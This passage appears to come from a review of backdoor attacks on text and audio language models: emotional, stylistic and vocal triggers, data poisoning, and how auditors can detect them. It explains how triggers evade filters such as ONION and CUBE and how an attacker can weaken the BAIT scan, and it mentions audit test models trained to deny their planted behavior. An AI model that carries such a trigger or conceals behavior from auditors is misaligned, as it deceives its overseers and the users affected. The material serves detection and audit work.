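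The legal trigger also activated on 11.0 to 73.5% of ordinary support tickets, compared with 0.5 to 13.0% of ordinary general instructions, perhaps because these tickets sound more like legal language. If so, an informal trigger would also activate often by accident in a voice product, where most callers speak informally, and someone would probably notice quickly. Formal or legal wording is more useful to test in voice products because it is rarer in speech.

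### How emotional wording became a trigger

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used emotional wording as the trigger, with no fixed phrase or structure. They described emotions by valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how intense), which gives four combinations: hostile, cold, excited and humble. A language model rewrote ordinary requests to fit one of the four. One result was "Hey, do you understand??? What is a cloud computing platform?"

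To keep the meaning the same, the researchers generated eight versions of each request and measured how similar each was to the original:

similarity = cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

Here x is the original text, x′ is a rewritten version, and φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The procedure kept the version most similar to the original even when its similarity was below the threshold of 0.8, so the threshold had no effect. One candidate in the paper turned a request to correct a sentence into a request to "Remove the sentence and grammar, or errors." The instructions to the rewriting model specified valence and arousal, but the procedure did not score how emotional the result was.

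A control experiment gives better evidence that emotion was the trigger. Liu and colleagues compared 200 emotional requests of each kind with versions rewritten to remove the emotion. The emotional versions activated the backdoor 93 to 99% of the time, and the unemotional ones never did. Both sets had been rewritten, so traces of rewriting alone can't explain the difference.

The main experiments used four models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and a poisoning rate of about 1%. On the instruction task, the backdoor made the model answer with a fixed sentence about humanity and AI. On the other two tasks, it made the model output a fixed label.

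| Task | Poisoned examples | Trigger success rate | Largest drop in clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 364 | 99.30–99.75% | 0.3 points (Vicuna) |
| Sorting news by topic | 810 | 98.25–100% | 5.1 points (Mistral) |
| Sorting questions by type | 55 | 100% | 2.2 points (Qwen2.5) |

On three additional models (GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B), the trigger worked on 98.75% to 99.50% of instructions. The clean score for instructions measures average similarity to a single reference answer, so it could miss a moderate loss of quality. Mistral's drop on news is large enough for a buyer to notice, but several of the researchers' other attacks on Mistral caused a similar or larger drop, so the drop may have little to do with emotion.

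### Capitals, punctuation and emoji

Many of the emotional requests contained capitals, repeated punctuation or emoji, which a speech recognizer may not write. Liu and colleagues tested how much these features mattered on 500 requests. These are the averages over the four main models:

| Request | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% |
| Neutral, with capitals | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
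| Neutral, with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with all three | 45.3% |
| Emotional, with all three removed or reduced | 93.1% |
| Emotional, as written | 98.4% |

They call the surface features by-products of emotional expression. This understates their effect, because the three together activated the backdoor almost half the time without any emotional wording. The 93.1% figure matters more for speech, though, because it suggests that the wording alone could activate the backdoor in a voice product.

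Real transcription might remove more than this experiment did. Liu and colleagues reduced a run of exclamation marks to one and left swear words in the text. Some speech recognizers output no punctuation, and a product may mask swear words.

### Why a filter for rare words misses the trigger

The text filter ONION looks for words that don't fit their sentence. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For each word i, it calculates

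fᵢ = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity of the text without word i

and deletes the word if fᵢ is above a threshold. Suppose "cf" raises the perplexity of a sentence from 40 to 300. Removing it gives fᵢ = 260, so the filter deletes it. In "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure," removing a word usually makes the sentence less fluent, so fᵢ is low or negative. In an angry request the filter might delete one swear word, but the rest of the sentence would still sound angry.

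The results fit this explanation. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, ONION lowered the success rate by an average of 66.9 points for rare-word triggers and 0.8 points for style triggers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ONION flagged 5.7% of emotional news items and 5.3% of clean ones. The trigger still worked on at least 97% of inputs in every model and task tested.

Checking the perplexity of the whole text doesn't help either, because a rewritten request can be more fluent than an ordinary one. Wei and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 10.75 for requests rewritten as step-by-step instructions and 19.12 for the originals.

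Two other defenses failed against emotional wording, but they did badly against fixed words too, so the results are weak evidence about emotion in particular. CUBE, which groups similar training examples and removes suspicious groups, found none of the 55 questions poisoned with emotional wording and only 16% of the examples poisoned with fixed words. SANDE, a repair method, lowered the attack's success rate from 99.55% to 99.45% for emotional wording and from 89.95% to 89.45% for fixed words.

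Further training on clean data helped more, but after four passes through the data, the emotional trigger still worked 94.1% of the time in Llama 2 and 90.4% in Vicuna. In Llama 2, the same training nearly eliminated a trigger based on a fixed sentence structure, which then worked only 0.55% of the time, but in Vicuna that trigger still worked 85.0% of the time. A repair that succeeds in one model may therefore fail in another, even with the same kind of trigger.

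### Text defenses that still work

CleanGen stopped the emotional trigger completely in Llama 2, without lowering clean performance noticeably. It ignores the input and checks each token that the suspect model is about to write against a clean reference model. It replaces the token if

p(token in suspect model) / p(token in reference model) > 20

If the suspect model gives the next word of the attacker's sentence a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900 and CleanGen replaces the word. CleanGen does this whether the trigger is one word or the tone of a whole paragraph.

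The defense requires a trusted model trained for the same task and access to both models' probabilities, which an auditor of a closed product may not have. The attacker's sentence was also easy to detect because a clean model would almost never write it. If a backdoor changed "approved" to "declined" and both words were plausible under the trusted model, the ratio could stay below 20.

Scanning a model for suspicious outputs can also work, but an attacker can make it much less effective. BAIT looks for phrases that a model produces unusually consistently. It found the attacker's phrase in 91.4% of the models that Wei and colleagues backdoored, but in only 31.9% when they also trained the models to begin every answer with a harmless stock sentence. An auditor whose scan finds a harmless phrase should therefore keep looking.

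Other methods help with triggers based on sentence structure or style, but they may not carry over to emotion. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), a structural trigger in Llama 3 8B still succeeded 23.1% of the time after a repair method was applied, compared with 41.2% under a defense that works while the model is in use. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) reports that BDMMT, which compares how slightly altered copies of a model respond to an input, can detect style triggers.

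Paraphrasing the request takes less work, but *Probe before You Talk* (2025) explains that this defense assumes a paraphrase removes the trigger and keeps the meaning. That assumption often fails when the trigger is a sentence structure. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues translated movie-review sentences into Chinese and back, which lowered the trigger's success rate in BERT only from 98.2% to 91.6%. Rewriting every sentence into a common structure lowered it to 62.0%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 90.9% to 79.3%.

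Ordinary paraphrasing may be even less suitable for emotion, because language models tend to add emotional wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that their revisions of essays increased positive language by 37 to 54% and negative language by 24 to 38%, while human edits typically changed either by less than 5%. Explicitly telling the paraphrasing model to remove emotion is better, since Liu and colleagues' unemotional versions never activated the backdoor. This could be a poor permanent filter, because a support agent may need to know that a caller is upset. But an auditor can use it on logged requests to check whether removing the emotion changes the answer for no sensible reason.

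### Would the trigger survive a speech recognizer?

Liu and colleagues tested only written requests. Speech could weaken their trigger, because the recognizer may drop punctuation, mask swear words or mistranscribe an angry speaker. People also express anger differently when they talk, so a backdoor trained on angry text written by a language model may not respond to them. Speech could also strengthen the trigger if the recognizer adds an exclamation mark because someone shouted, which would give the text model a sign of the speaker's tone even when the words are neutral.

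Researchers who already have a model with this backdoor could measure each effect separately. They would give the model 100 requests in several forms and count the activations. Here is an invented result:

| Input to the text model | Activations out of 100 | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional request as typed | 98 | |
| Same request in the recognizer's format | 92 | Lost capitals, punctuation and emoji |
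| Transcript of someone reading it calmly | 88 | Ordinary recognition errors |
| Transcript of the same person reading it angrily | 80 | Extra errors caused by the angry voice |
| Transcript of that person making the request angrily in their own words | 55 | Difference between written and spoken anger |

Testers would also need transcripts of neutral requests read in an angry voice. If these activated the backdoor 10 times out of 100 and transcripts of calm readings never did, the angry voice would be affecting the text model through the transcript. Comparing the two sets of transcripts would show whether punctuation or recognition errors were responsible.

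Even a large loss would not make the trigger hard to find. If the trigger worked on only 20% of transcripts and each attempt were independent, 20 requests would set it off at least once 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). An auditor of a cascaded system can do most of this testing by typing, as long as the text matches the recognizer's format. Twenty requests in each of the four kinds of emotion, plus 20 in a formal register, make 100 inputs each for the suspect model and a clean copy.

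The test should include all four kinds of emotion, because a model that learned only humble wording as its trigger might show no hidden behavior when a request is angry. Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether one backdoored model reacted to all four or whether they trained a separate model for each.

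## Designing an audit that varies the voice as well as the words

An auditor can test emotional wording with typed text, but testing an audio language model requires recordings, and the result depends on who speaks and how. Some safety tests use a single calm synthetic voice, so they could cover every kind of harmful request without including the tone, pace or accent that activates a backdoor.

### What current benchmarks leave constant

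*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses a single neutral female voice with an American accent for every request, to keep accent, emotion and prosody from affecting the results. This works for comparing spoken requests with written ones, but it can't reveal a trigger that depends on how the speaker sounds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which gives models a video and a question about it, also uses one adult female voice in its main test. A side test varies the speaker's apparent age and sex, but only for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

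*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varies much more. In half of the benchmark, the words are harmless and only the voice or the background gives a reason to answer differently. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car. The recordings include seven groups of English accents and three age groups. But the safety test for emotion compares only neutral and angry speech, so it could miss a backdoor triggered by sadness. None of the 22 tasks isolates speed, pitch, whispering or hesitation.

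Yang and colleagues vary speed in AOR-Bench, but they appear to use only six of the 18 possible combinations of speed, emotion and gender. Changing one feature of an ordinary voice at a time would give six combinations, counting the original (1 + 2 + 2 + 1), so the benchmark probably contains no clips that are both fast and angry.

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sampled combinations of language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. They were looking for any version of a request that drew a harmful answer, so the overall result doesn't show which feature mattered. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreak*, distorted recordings in time, frequency and amplitude, which differs from having people speak in different ways.

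Most of these recordings are synthetic. Wang and colleagues explain that synthesis is the only practical way to change one property of a voice while keeping everything else the same. They also report that AudioTrust, a benchmark with real recordings, doesn't keep the words fixed when the voice changes. RedVox, the benchmark by Savoldi and colleagues, uses the voices of real volunteers but compares accent groups and genders rather than tones or speeds.

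System cards, in which developers describe a model's testing, tend to cover less. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tests with three of the company's own voices and 27 others, from English speakers in many countries. OpenAI found no difference in safety behavior between them. The inputs were synthetic, and the company acknowledged that such tests may miss the effects of intonation, emotional tone, background noise and people talking over each other.

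OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists child-like voices and audio perturbations among the things red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) tested, but it doesn't mention accent, emotional tone or speaking rate. Another evaluation starts with real users' recordings, but OpenAI's description ("We then transcribe the audio, generate the model's response") doesn't make clear whether the model receives the audio or only the transcript. If it receives only the transcript, the test can't reveal a vocal trigger. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card for GPT-Live-1.1, which an auditor of that version should check.

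The safety sections of two Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), name no vocal features, though both cards cover the voice elsewhere. The first reports a capability test in which speakers correct themselves, and the second warns that non-native accents can confuse the translation model's language detection.

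| Benchmark or card | Varied in safety tests | Constant, or not mentioned | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxSafeBench (Wang and colleagues) | Anger, slurring, age, accent, gender | Speed, pitch, whispering, hesitation | Mostly synthetic |
| AOR-Bench (Yang and colleagues) | Emotion, speed, gender | Pitch, accent, age, whispering, hesitation | Synthetic |
| Feng, Liang and colleagues | Accent, emotion, age, gender, speed, pitch | Whispering, hesitation | Synthetic |
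| *Safety for Whom?* | Age and sex, in one model | Everything else | Synthetic |
| *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* | Nothing | One neutral voice | Synthetic |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Accent, gender | Emotion, speed, pitch, age, whispering, hesitation | Synthetic |
| GPT-Live (OpenAI) | Child-like voices, audio perturbations | Emotion, speed, accent, whispering, hesitation | Real and synthetic |
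| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Google DeepMind) | No vocal feature named | All | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio (Google DeepMind) | No vocal feature named | All | Not stated |

A developer may have run tests that it left out of the card, so an auditor should ask about them. On this evidence, though, audits are most likely to miss whispering, hesitation and combinations of features. Speed also gets little attention, although it was one of the two most reliable triggers in Lin and colleagues' study.

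### Matched recordings with one change at a time

The audit starts with a fixed set of requests, and fifty is a workable number. Twenty are harmful requests that the model refuses in an ordinary voice, 20 are harmless requests that it answers, and 10 lead to an action, such as moving an appointment or paying a bill in a simulated account. The harmless requests need checking first, because the ten open models that Feng, Liang and colleagues tested refused 17.1% of harmless requests on average, with no attack or added defense.

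Each speaker reads every request in an ordinary voice and then again with one feature changed. The words must stay the same, but checking them with speech recognition can introduce a bias. Wang and colleagues transcribed their synthetic clips with Whisper and discarded any with a word error rate above 5%. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. Such a filter may remove the strongest accents, which could be the ones that trigger the hidden behavior. It is better for a person to listen to the rejected clips and keep those with the right words.

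To test hesitation without changing the words, the auditor should use silent pauses, because an "um" could appear in the transcript. GPT-Live listens continuously and decides when to respond, so it might answer during a pause, before the speaker has finished. The auditor should record when each reply begins to avoid mistaking an answer to half a request for hidden behavior.

Before the test, the auditor should write down which reactions to the voice are sensible. If a child asks how to use a power drill, the model should suggest getting an adult to help. In VoxSafeBench, GPT-4o-Audio answered every such request directly, so a suspect model that reacts to a child's voice may be better trained than GPT-4o-Audio.

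A useful control is to state the vocal cue in writing. Wang and colleagues gave text models transcripts with added sentences such as "The speaker is a child." The safest text model took the cue into account in 92.5% of the child-voice requests, while the best audio model did so in 49.3% when given the child's voice. An auditor can type a request with the words "The speaker is sad" and compare the model's answer with its answer to a sad recording. A strong reaction to the sad voice but not to the written cue would reverse the usual pattern and be worth investigating.

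### From single features to pairs

Suppose the audit covers six emotions, three speeds, eight accents and two genders. Testing an ordinary voice, then changing one feature at a time, takes 1 + 5 + 2 + 7 + 1 = 16 conditions. This finds any trigger that depends on only one of those features, provided it works often enough to detect, but misses a trigger that requires speech to be both sad and fast.

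Testing every combination takes 6 × 3 × 8 × 2 = 288 conditions, but the auditor can cover every pair of values in only 48. To do this, the auditor combines each of the six emotions with each of the eight accents once, then distributes the speeds and genders so that each value also appears with every value of the other features. Eight of the 48 conditions include sadness, so a trigger that needs only sadness is tested eight times, while one that needs sadness and a particular accent is tested once. The audit can still miss a trigger that requires three features at once.

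Feng, Liang and colleagues measured about 3.3 seconds per ordinary request for synthesizing the speech, getting the answer and scoring it. At that speed, with one synthetic voice per condition and one call at a time, the sizes are:

| Test | Conditions | Calls with 50 requests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 16 | 800 | 44 minutes |
| Every pair of values | 48 | 2,400 | 2.2 hours |
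| Every combination | 288 | 14,400 | 13.3 hours |

Running the same calls on a clean copy of the model, to measure its ordinary reactions to tone, doubles these numbers. Computing time is still no reason to leave features out, because adding a higher pitch, a lower pitch, whispering, hesitation, a child's voice and an older voice to the first test takes six more conditions, or 300 calls.

Human recordings are the expensive part. With three speakers for each combination of accent and gender, the full test needs 48 people. Each would record 50 requests in 18 combinations of emotion and speed, or 900 clips each and 43,200 in total. A more realistic plan is to use synthetic speech to test pairs of features and human speech to test single features, then have people record any combination that produces an odd result.

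When a combination of features produces something odd, the auditor changes them back to normal one at a time. If a sad, fast voice produces the odd output, but neither a sad voice at normal speed nor a fast voice in a neutral tone does, the trigger probably requires both sadness and speed.

Song and colleagues searched with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. This works best when a voice slightly closer to the trigger makes the output slightly worse. A backdoor may not affect the output until the trigger is complete, so an audit shouldn't rely on this method alone.

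### What a result of zero can rule out

When n independent calls produce no hits, the highest trigger rate p still reasonably consistent with that result is the one that would produce no hits 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

p is about 1% for 300 calls, 5.8% for the 50 calls in one condition, and 13.9% for the 20 harmful requests alone. Zero hits across all 14,400 calls suggest an average rate below about 0.02%, but the rate in any one condition could still be close to 6%.

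The result also applies only to the voices tested, so three hundred calls by one speaker show little about anyone else, even someone with the same accent. If a trigger activates reliably for some speakers with a certain accent and never for others, the same formula applies to the number of speakers. If none of three speakers activates it, up to 63% of people with that accent still might. That limit falls to 26% with ten speakers and 5% with 59. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on adding speakers than on having the same few people read more requests.

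If a trigger depends on one person's voice, an auditor who tests 1,000 speakers chosen at random from a million has only a 0.1% chance of including that person. A backdoor that similar voices also activate is easier to find. If one voice in every 1,000 were similar enough, the same sample would include at least one such voice about 63% of the time. To find a backdoor that only the target's voice activates, the auditor needs the list of likely targets described in the section on named speakers.

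### When the grader reads only the transcript

A grader that reads only transcripts can miss the hidden behavior as well as its trigger. OpenAI scored only the text of GPT-4o's replies, except in tests that needed the audio, such as those for voice cloning. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice by accident, and the transcript of such a reply could look normal.

The transcript can also be wrong. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes spoken replies from gpt-realtime-2 that had nothing to do with the task, while the log showed a normal comparison of plans. This happened two or three times in about two weeks of testing. It is one user's account of an intermittent fault, but it is a good reason to save the audio of each reply and transcribe it with an independent recognizer.

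For each call, an auditor should keep:

- the recording that went in, with its speaker, emotion, speed and other features
- the product's own transcript of the request
- any message the live model sent to another model
- every tool call, including details such as the amount and the recipient
- the audio of the reply, with the product's transcript and an independent one

Checking the tool calls matters because a model could say "Your appointment is on Friday" but book Thursday. Checking only the spoken reply and its transcript would miss the mismatch.

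Filtering answers before scoring can discard evidence of a trigger. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* scores only the requests that the model understood correctly, so that mishearing doesn't look like good or bad safety behavior. But if a trigger made the model answer "I am hacked", the filter would probably remove that answer as a failure to understand. VoxSafeBench likewise puts broken and off-topic answers in a separate category that doesn't count as either ignoring the cue or responding to it. An audit needs to count these answers separately for each voice. A rise from 2% of replies to neutral speech to 60% of replies to sad speech, for example, may be the main finding.

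*Safety for Whom?* sorts replies into refusals, safety-aware answers, unsafe answers and failures unrelated to safety. Applying these four labels both with and without the suspected trigger would avoid the mismatch between measures in Lin and colleagues' results. An audit should add a fifth label for wrong actions.

### Synthetic voices and chance findings

Synthetic speech can be adequate for measuring a model's ordinary behavior. Wang and colleagues repeated four tests with human recordings of the same scripts, and the average scores differed from those for synthetic speech by at most 3.2 percentage points. In the emotion test, models took the speaker's anger into account 5.5% of the time with synthetic voices and 8.5% with human ones. But these models had not been tampered with, and averages across models and languages can hide larger differences in a single model or language.

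If the neutral and sad clips come from different synthesizers, a model that reacts strongly to the sad ones may be responding to the second synthesizer. The control recordings described earlier would reveal this. A backdoor may also depend on a detail of real sadness that the synthesizer doesn't reproduce. For example, a tampered model might give odd answers to none of 50 synthetic sad clips, but to 40 of the same requests when people record them. An auditor who used only the synthetic clips would clear that model. An audit should also list the speech engine used for each voice, as *Safety for Whom?* does.

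Testing many voices also produces false alarms by chance. Suppose 2% of an untampered model's outputs look suspicious whatever the voice. With 50 calls per condition, the expected number of suspicious outputs is one. The chance of four or more in any single condition is 1.8%, so an ordinary 5% test would flag that result. But among 288 conditions, about five would reach four by chance. An auditor who reported only those five could make an untampered model appear to have several triggers.

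A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of conditions, which gives 0.017% and raises the threshold from four suspicious outputs to seven. A strong trigger would still be easy to detect. One that works 90% of the time would produce about 45 suspicious outputs, and even one that works 20% of the time would reach seven in about nine tests out of ten. The auditor can also retest every flagged condition with 50 new requests. If both rounds use a threshold of four, an average of about 0.1 of the 288 conditions would pass both by chance.

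The same problem arises when a request counts as successful if any version of it works. Feng, Liang and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers rose from 7.1% with a plain recording to 45.8% when any of several vocal versions could succeed. As with Qian and Li's GPT-4o result, repetition could explain part of the increase, since eight or nine independent tries at 7.1% each would produce at least one harmful answer about 45.8% of the time. To find out how much the voice contributed, a tester would repeat the plain recording as many times as there were vocal versions.

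Results also vary between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran two models three times at each of four temperatures, the largest standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points. An auditor who sees a five-point effect in one run should repeat the run before looking for an explanation.

### Has anyone searched blind for a vocal trigger?

In all the attacks discussed so far, the researchers knew the trigger when they tested the model. A blind audit would test whether someone could find it without that knowledge. One team would plant a behavior, and another would try to identify it. We found no published study in which auditors searched a speech model this way for a vocal trigger. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' view that research on attacks against audio language models is far ahead of research on defenses.

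Researchers have built audit tests for text models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models that have planted behaviors. The instructions for generating its data tell a model to show its behavior when relevant but deny having it, even when asked directly. In one test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an AI auditor must guess a model's secret word from a single prompt and answer.

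*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives an AI auditor a transcript of a model's answers to several questions, each asked in a new conversation. It instructs the auditor to describe the model's hidden behavior and to "commit to the single most likely hidden behavior, even if the evidence is weak." That instruction suits an experiment in which most models have a hidden behavior, but it would encourage false accusations in an audit of a commercial product.

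This kind of auditor would need changes to work on speech. From transcripts alone, it could notice that some answers were strange, but not that the strange answers all followed sad recordings. It would need the audio, or at least a label for each voice. It would also need a way to choose new voices, because no set of questions can reveal a sadness trigger if the same cheerful voice asks them all.

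Audit designers also need to check that a planted behavior works before asking anyone to find it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two requirements before testing 13 models from *AuditBench*. The behavior had to appear in more than 50% of responses to prompts designed to trigger it. The rate also had to exceed that of an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, by more than 20 percentage points at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Only seven models passed. If an audit had failed on one of the other six, it might have been because the behavior was too weak, even if the audit method was sound.

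The 50% requirement is too strict for deciding whether a product is safe. The backdoor that reversed the meaning of Judi Dench's sentences worked only 35% of the time, so it would not have met the requirement. Setting thresholds in advance is still useful because it prevents an auditor from choosing them after seeing which voices produced odd results.

A first blind test for speech could use 20 copies of an audio language model. The organizers would plant a vocal trigger in ten, such as sadness, a fast pace or one volunteer's voice, and check each trigger with human recordings. They would give the other ten similar further training without a trigger, so that signs of fine-tuning alone wouldn't identify the tampered models. The auditors would have to say which models were tampered with and what activated them. With only ten clean models, the true rate of false accusations could be as high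 as 26% even if the auditors accused none of them.

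## Checking training data and reused components for poisoned speech

Testing a finished model can reveal a vocal trigger only if one of the test voices has it. A team that holds the training data can look for the poisoned examples instead, because each contains both the trigger and the attacker's output. Many teams don't have that data. If the tampering happened at the model's provider, which Krčo and colleagues consider possible, the customer has only the finished component to examine.

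### What a text filter can catch

A training example for a speech model pairs a recording with the text the model should produce. A text filter checks that text, and sometimes a transcript of the recording, so it can't find a vocal trigger. It may still find the output the attacker paired with the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested text filters on data with vocal triggers, so the three cases below are inferred from how published attacks built their data.

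Poisoned examples are easiest to catch when their answers are harmful. Lin and colleagues paired triggered requests with answers that the model should have refused to give. Safety training data should pair every harmful request with a refusal, so a filter that looks for harmful answers should find most of the poisoned examples. If a set of 2,000 examples included 100 poisoned ones and the filter removed 95 of them, the remaining five would make up about 0.3% of the set. The attack on MiniCPM-o succeeded 85.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2%, so five examples might still leave a weak backdoor.

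A replaced transcript, such as "I am hacked", is also fairly easy to catch if the attacker uses the same sentence every time. Hundreds of audiobook or interview recordings rarely have exactly the same transcript, so counting duplicates would expose it. This doesn't work for a corpus like CREMA-D, whose actors all read the same sentences. A replaced transcript may also be too short for its recording. At an ordinary pace of 150 words per minute, a 12-second clip contains about 30 words, so a three-word transcript is suspicious whatever its wording.

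A single inserted "not" leaves a fluent sentence of the right length, so the text filter won't catch it. The team has to run an independent recognizer on the recordings and compare its transcripts with the ones in the data. Many of the differences will be false alarms. In Krčo and colleagues' study, the false alarm rate for the untampered model was 3.4%. At that rate, checking a set of 5,000 clean clips and 100 poisoned ones would flag about 170 of the clean clips and up to 100 of the poisoned ones.

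Sorting the 270 flagged clips by speaker is faster than listening to them all, which could take a day. If the comparison flagged 100 of one person's 120 clips but only about 3% of everyone else's, that person's voice is probably the trigger.

Some false labels look ordinary. EmoBack, the attack on speaker identification, used the name of another speaker in the dataset as the false label. A team would have to compare the voices to notice the mistake.

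### Comparing outputs across voices

For a vocal trigger to work, the training data has to link a feature of the voice to the attacker's output. A team can look for that link by measuring the voice in every recording and checking whether the outputs vary with it. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* and *Pmeta-TLA* both note that defenders could use pitch-analysis and speaker-verification models to find altered recordings, and *Pmeta-TLA* adds that they could do so before training. Both argue for subtler triggers for this reason. The first paper changes the rhythm, and the second converts only a short section of each recording to another voice.

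An unusual voice isn't suspicious by itself, since honest data contains plenty of sad, fast and accented speech. It becomes suspicious when it comes with unusual outputs. Suppose a safety dataset has 2,000 harmful requests. An attacker has paired 100 sad recordings with answers, and the other 1,900 recordings are not sad and have refusals. The team uses an emotion classifier that recognizes 80% of the sad recordings and wrongly labels 5% of the others as sad:

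| Classifier's label | Recordings | Answered instead of refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 175 | 80 (45.7%) |
| Not sad | 1,825 | 20 (1.1%) |

The link is obvious even with a mediocre classifier. Speaking rate is easier to measure, because it is the number of words divided by the length of the recording. If the trigger is one person's voice, the team would group the recordings by speaker.

This check finds only links to features that someone measured, and some of those links will be legitimate. In data from a call center, for example, angry callers may reach a manager more often than calm ones. The team has to read and listen to the examples behind each link before deciding whether it is a sign of poisoning.

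Even a planted trigger may not be an attack. *Bloodroot* (2025) describes backdoors as a way for owners of speech data to show that someone trained on it without permission, and uses audio watermarks as the triggers. A model trained on such data still learns a hidden reaction, so the team should remove the examples or ask the owner about them.

### How activation clustering works

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples without requiring anyone to name the trigger first. The steps are:

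1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with the same label, such as "angry", and record the model's internal state (its activations) for each one.
3. Reduce each state to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Divide the examples into k groups with an algorithm called k-means.
5. Inspect the groups, remove any that look poisoned, and train again.

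The method assumes that poisoned and genuine examples have the same label for different reasons. A genuine "angry" example has that label because the speaker sounds angry, while a poisoned one has it because of the trigger. If the model represents these reasons differently, the two kinds of example should form separate groups.

K-means chooses the groups to minimize

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where hᵢ is the internal state for example i and μ(i) is the average state of its group. The algorithm therefore favors whichever division makes the groups most compact, whether or not that division has anything to do with poisoning.

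Fortier and colleagues tested the method on their typewriter-click backdoors in emotion recognition, transcription, and age and gender prediction. They reduced each of the encoder's internal states to 20 numbers. Transcription has no fixed labels, so they mixed 10,000 clean examples with 500 poisoned ones. For age prediction, where the attacker wanted the model to output 25, they used all speakers aged 18 to 32.

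With two groups, the method failed on all four tasks. The recordings mostly separated by the speaker's gender. In the age task, for example, one group was 98% male and 35% poisoned, so removing it would have discarded nearly twice as many clean recordings as poisoned ones. The two groups didn't separate the poisoned recordings in the gender task either, even though those were of men whom the attacker had labeled female and a division by gender would have exposed them.

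With four groups, the poisoned recordings ended up together in a single group in every task. But the researchers found the number four by trial and error, and they knew which recordings were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know when to stop trying new numbers or which group to remove. In the emotion task, 84% of one group was recordings of many different actors saying "It's eleven o'clock", and two other groups reflected the speakers' gender, so someone looking for an odd group could easily have chosen the wrong one.

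### Why gender hides the poison

A simplified calculation shows why two groups are often too few. Suppose a feature divides n examples into two sets, one of which contains a share p of them, and the average internal states of the two sets are a distance d apart. Dividing the examples by that feature reduces the k-means total by

n·p(1 − p)·d²

If half the speakers are women, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for gender. In the transcription test, 4.8% of the examples were poisoned, so p(1 − p) is about 0.045 for poisoning. The poisoned examples would have to be about 2.3 times as far from the clean ones as the women's examples are from the men's for k-means to split the data by poisoning instead of gender.

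Poisoned recordings make up a larger share of a label when they all have that label. In the emotion task, the attackers poisoned about 7.5% of the recordings that weren't already angry and relabeled them "angry". If the six emotions were equally common, about 27% of the recordings labeled "angry" would then be poisoned. For the two-group method to separate these from the clean recordings, the poisoned and clean recordings would have to be only about 1.1 times as far apart as the genders, yet the method still failed.

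The problem gets worse at low poisoning rates. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) tested activation clustering on image classifiers with 0.4% of the training data poisoned. It used the silhouette score, which measures how clearly a set of examples separates into groups. An example's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. In one test, the average scores for the ten labels ranged from 0.307 to 0.343, so no label stood out as poisoned.

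The same paper found that another filter, spectral signatures, also failed. It finds the direction v in which the examples with one label vary most, scores each example by ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)², where hᵢ is the example's state and h̄ is the average state, and removes the examples with the highest scores. In speech, the direction of greatest variation may well correspond to gender. If only a few of the speakers with a given label were women, the filter might remove their recordings and leave the poisoned ones.

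### Clustering data with a vocal trigger

Fortier and colleagues tested only the click trigger, so any conclusion about prosody is an inference. A sad voice might be easier to separate than a click, because a clean encoder represents emotion clearly. But the same cluster would also contain unpoisoned sad recordings, and a cluster of sad speech looks normal, so clustering could isolate the trigger without giving anyone a reason to suspect it.

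Looking at the outputs within each group would help. A team could try every number of groups from two to ten, which gives 54 groups for each label, and have someone check 20 random examples from each group. At ten seconds per clip, listening to the 1,080 clips for each label would take three hours. If a quarter of a group were poisoned, 20 examples would include at least one poisoned clip 99.7% of the time. If only 5% were poisoned, the chance would fall to 64%.

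The reviewer has to compare the recording with its label. One clearly wrong transcript or speaker name is enough to justify checking the rest of the group more closely.

### What the training loss can show

A model's training loss measures how badly its predictions fit the training data. If poisoned examples were hard to learn, the loss might stay unusually high and reveal them. To check this, Lin and colleagues trained each model on clean data and on data with each trigger, then calculated the difference at every training step t:

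D(t) = loss with poisoned data − loss with clean data

They report that the loss curves were very similar and conclude that the attack is hard to detect this way. As evidence, they give the variance of D and its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean), treating low values of both as signs of a well-hidden attack.

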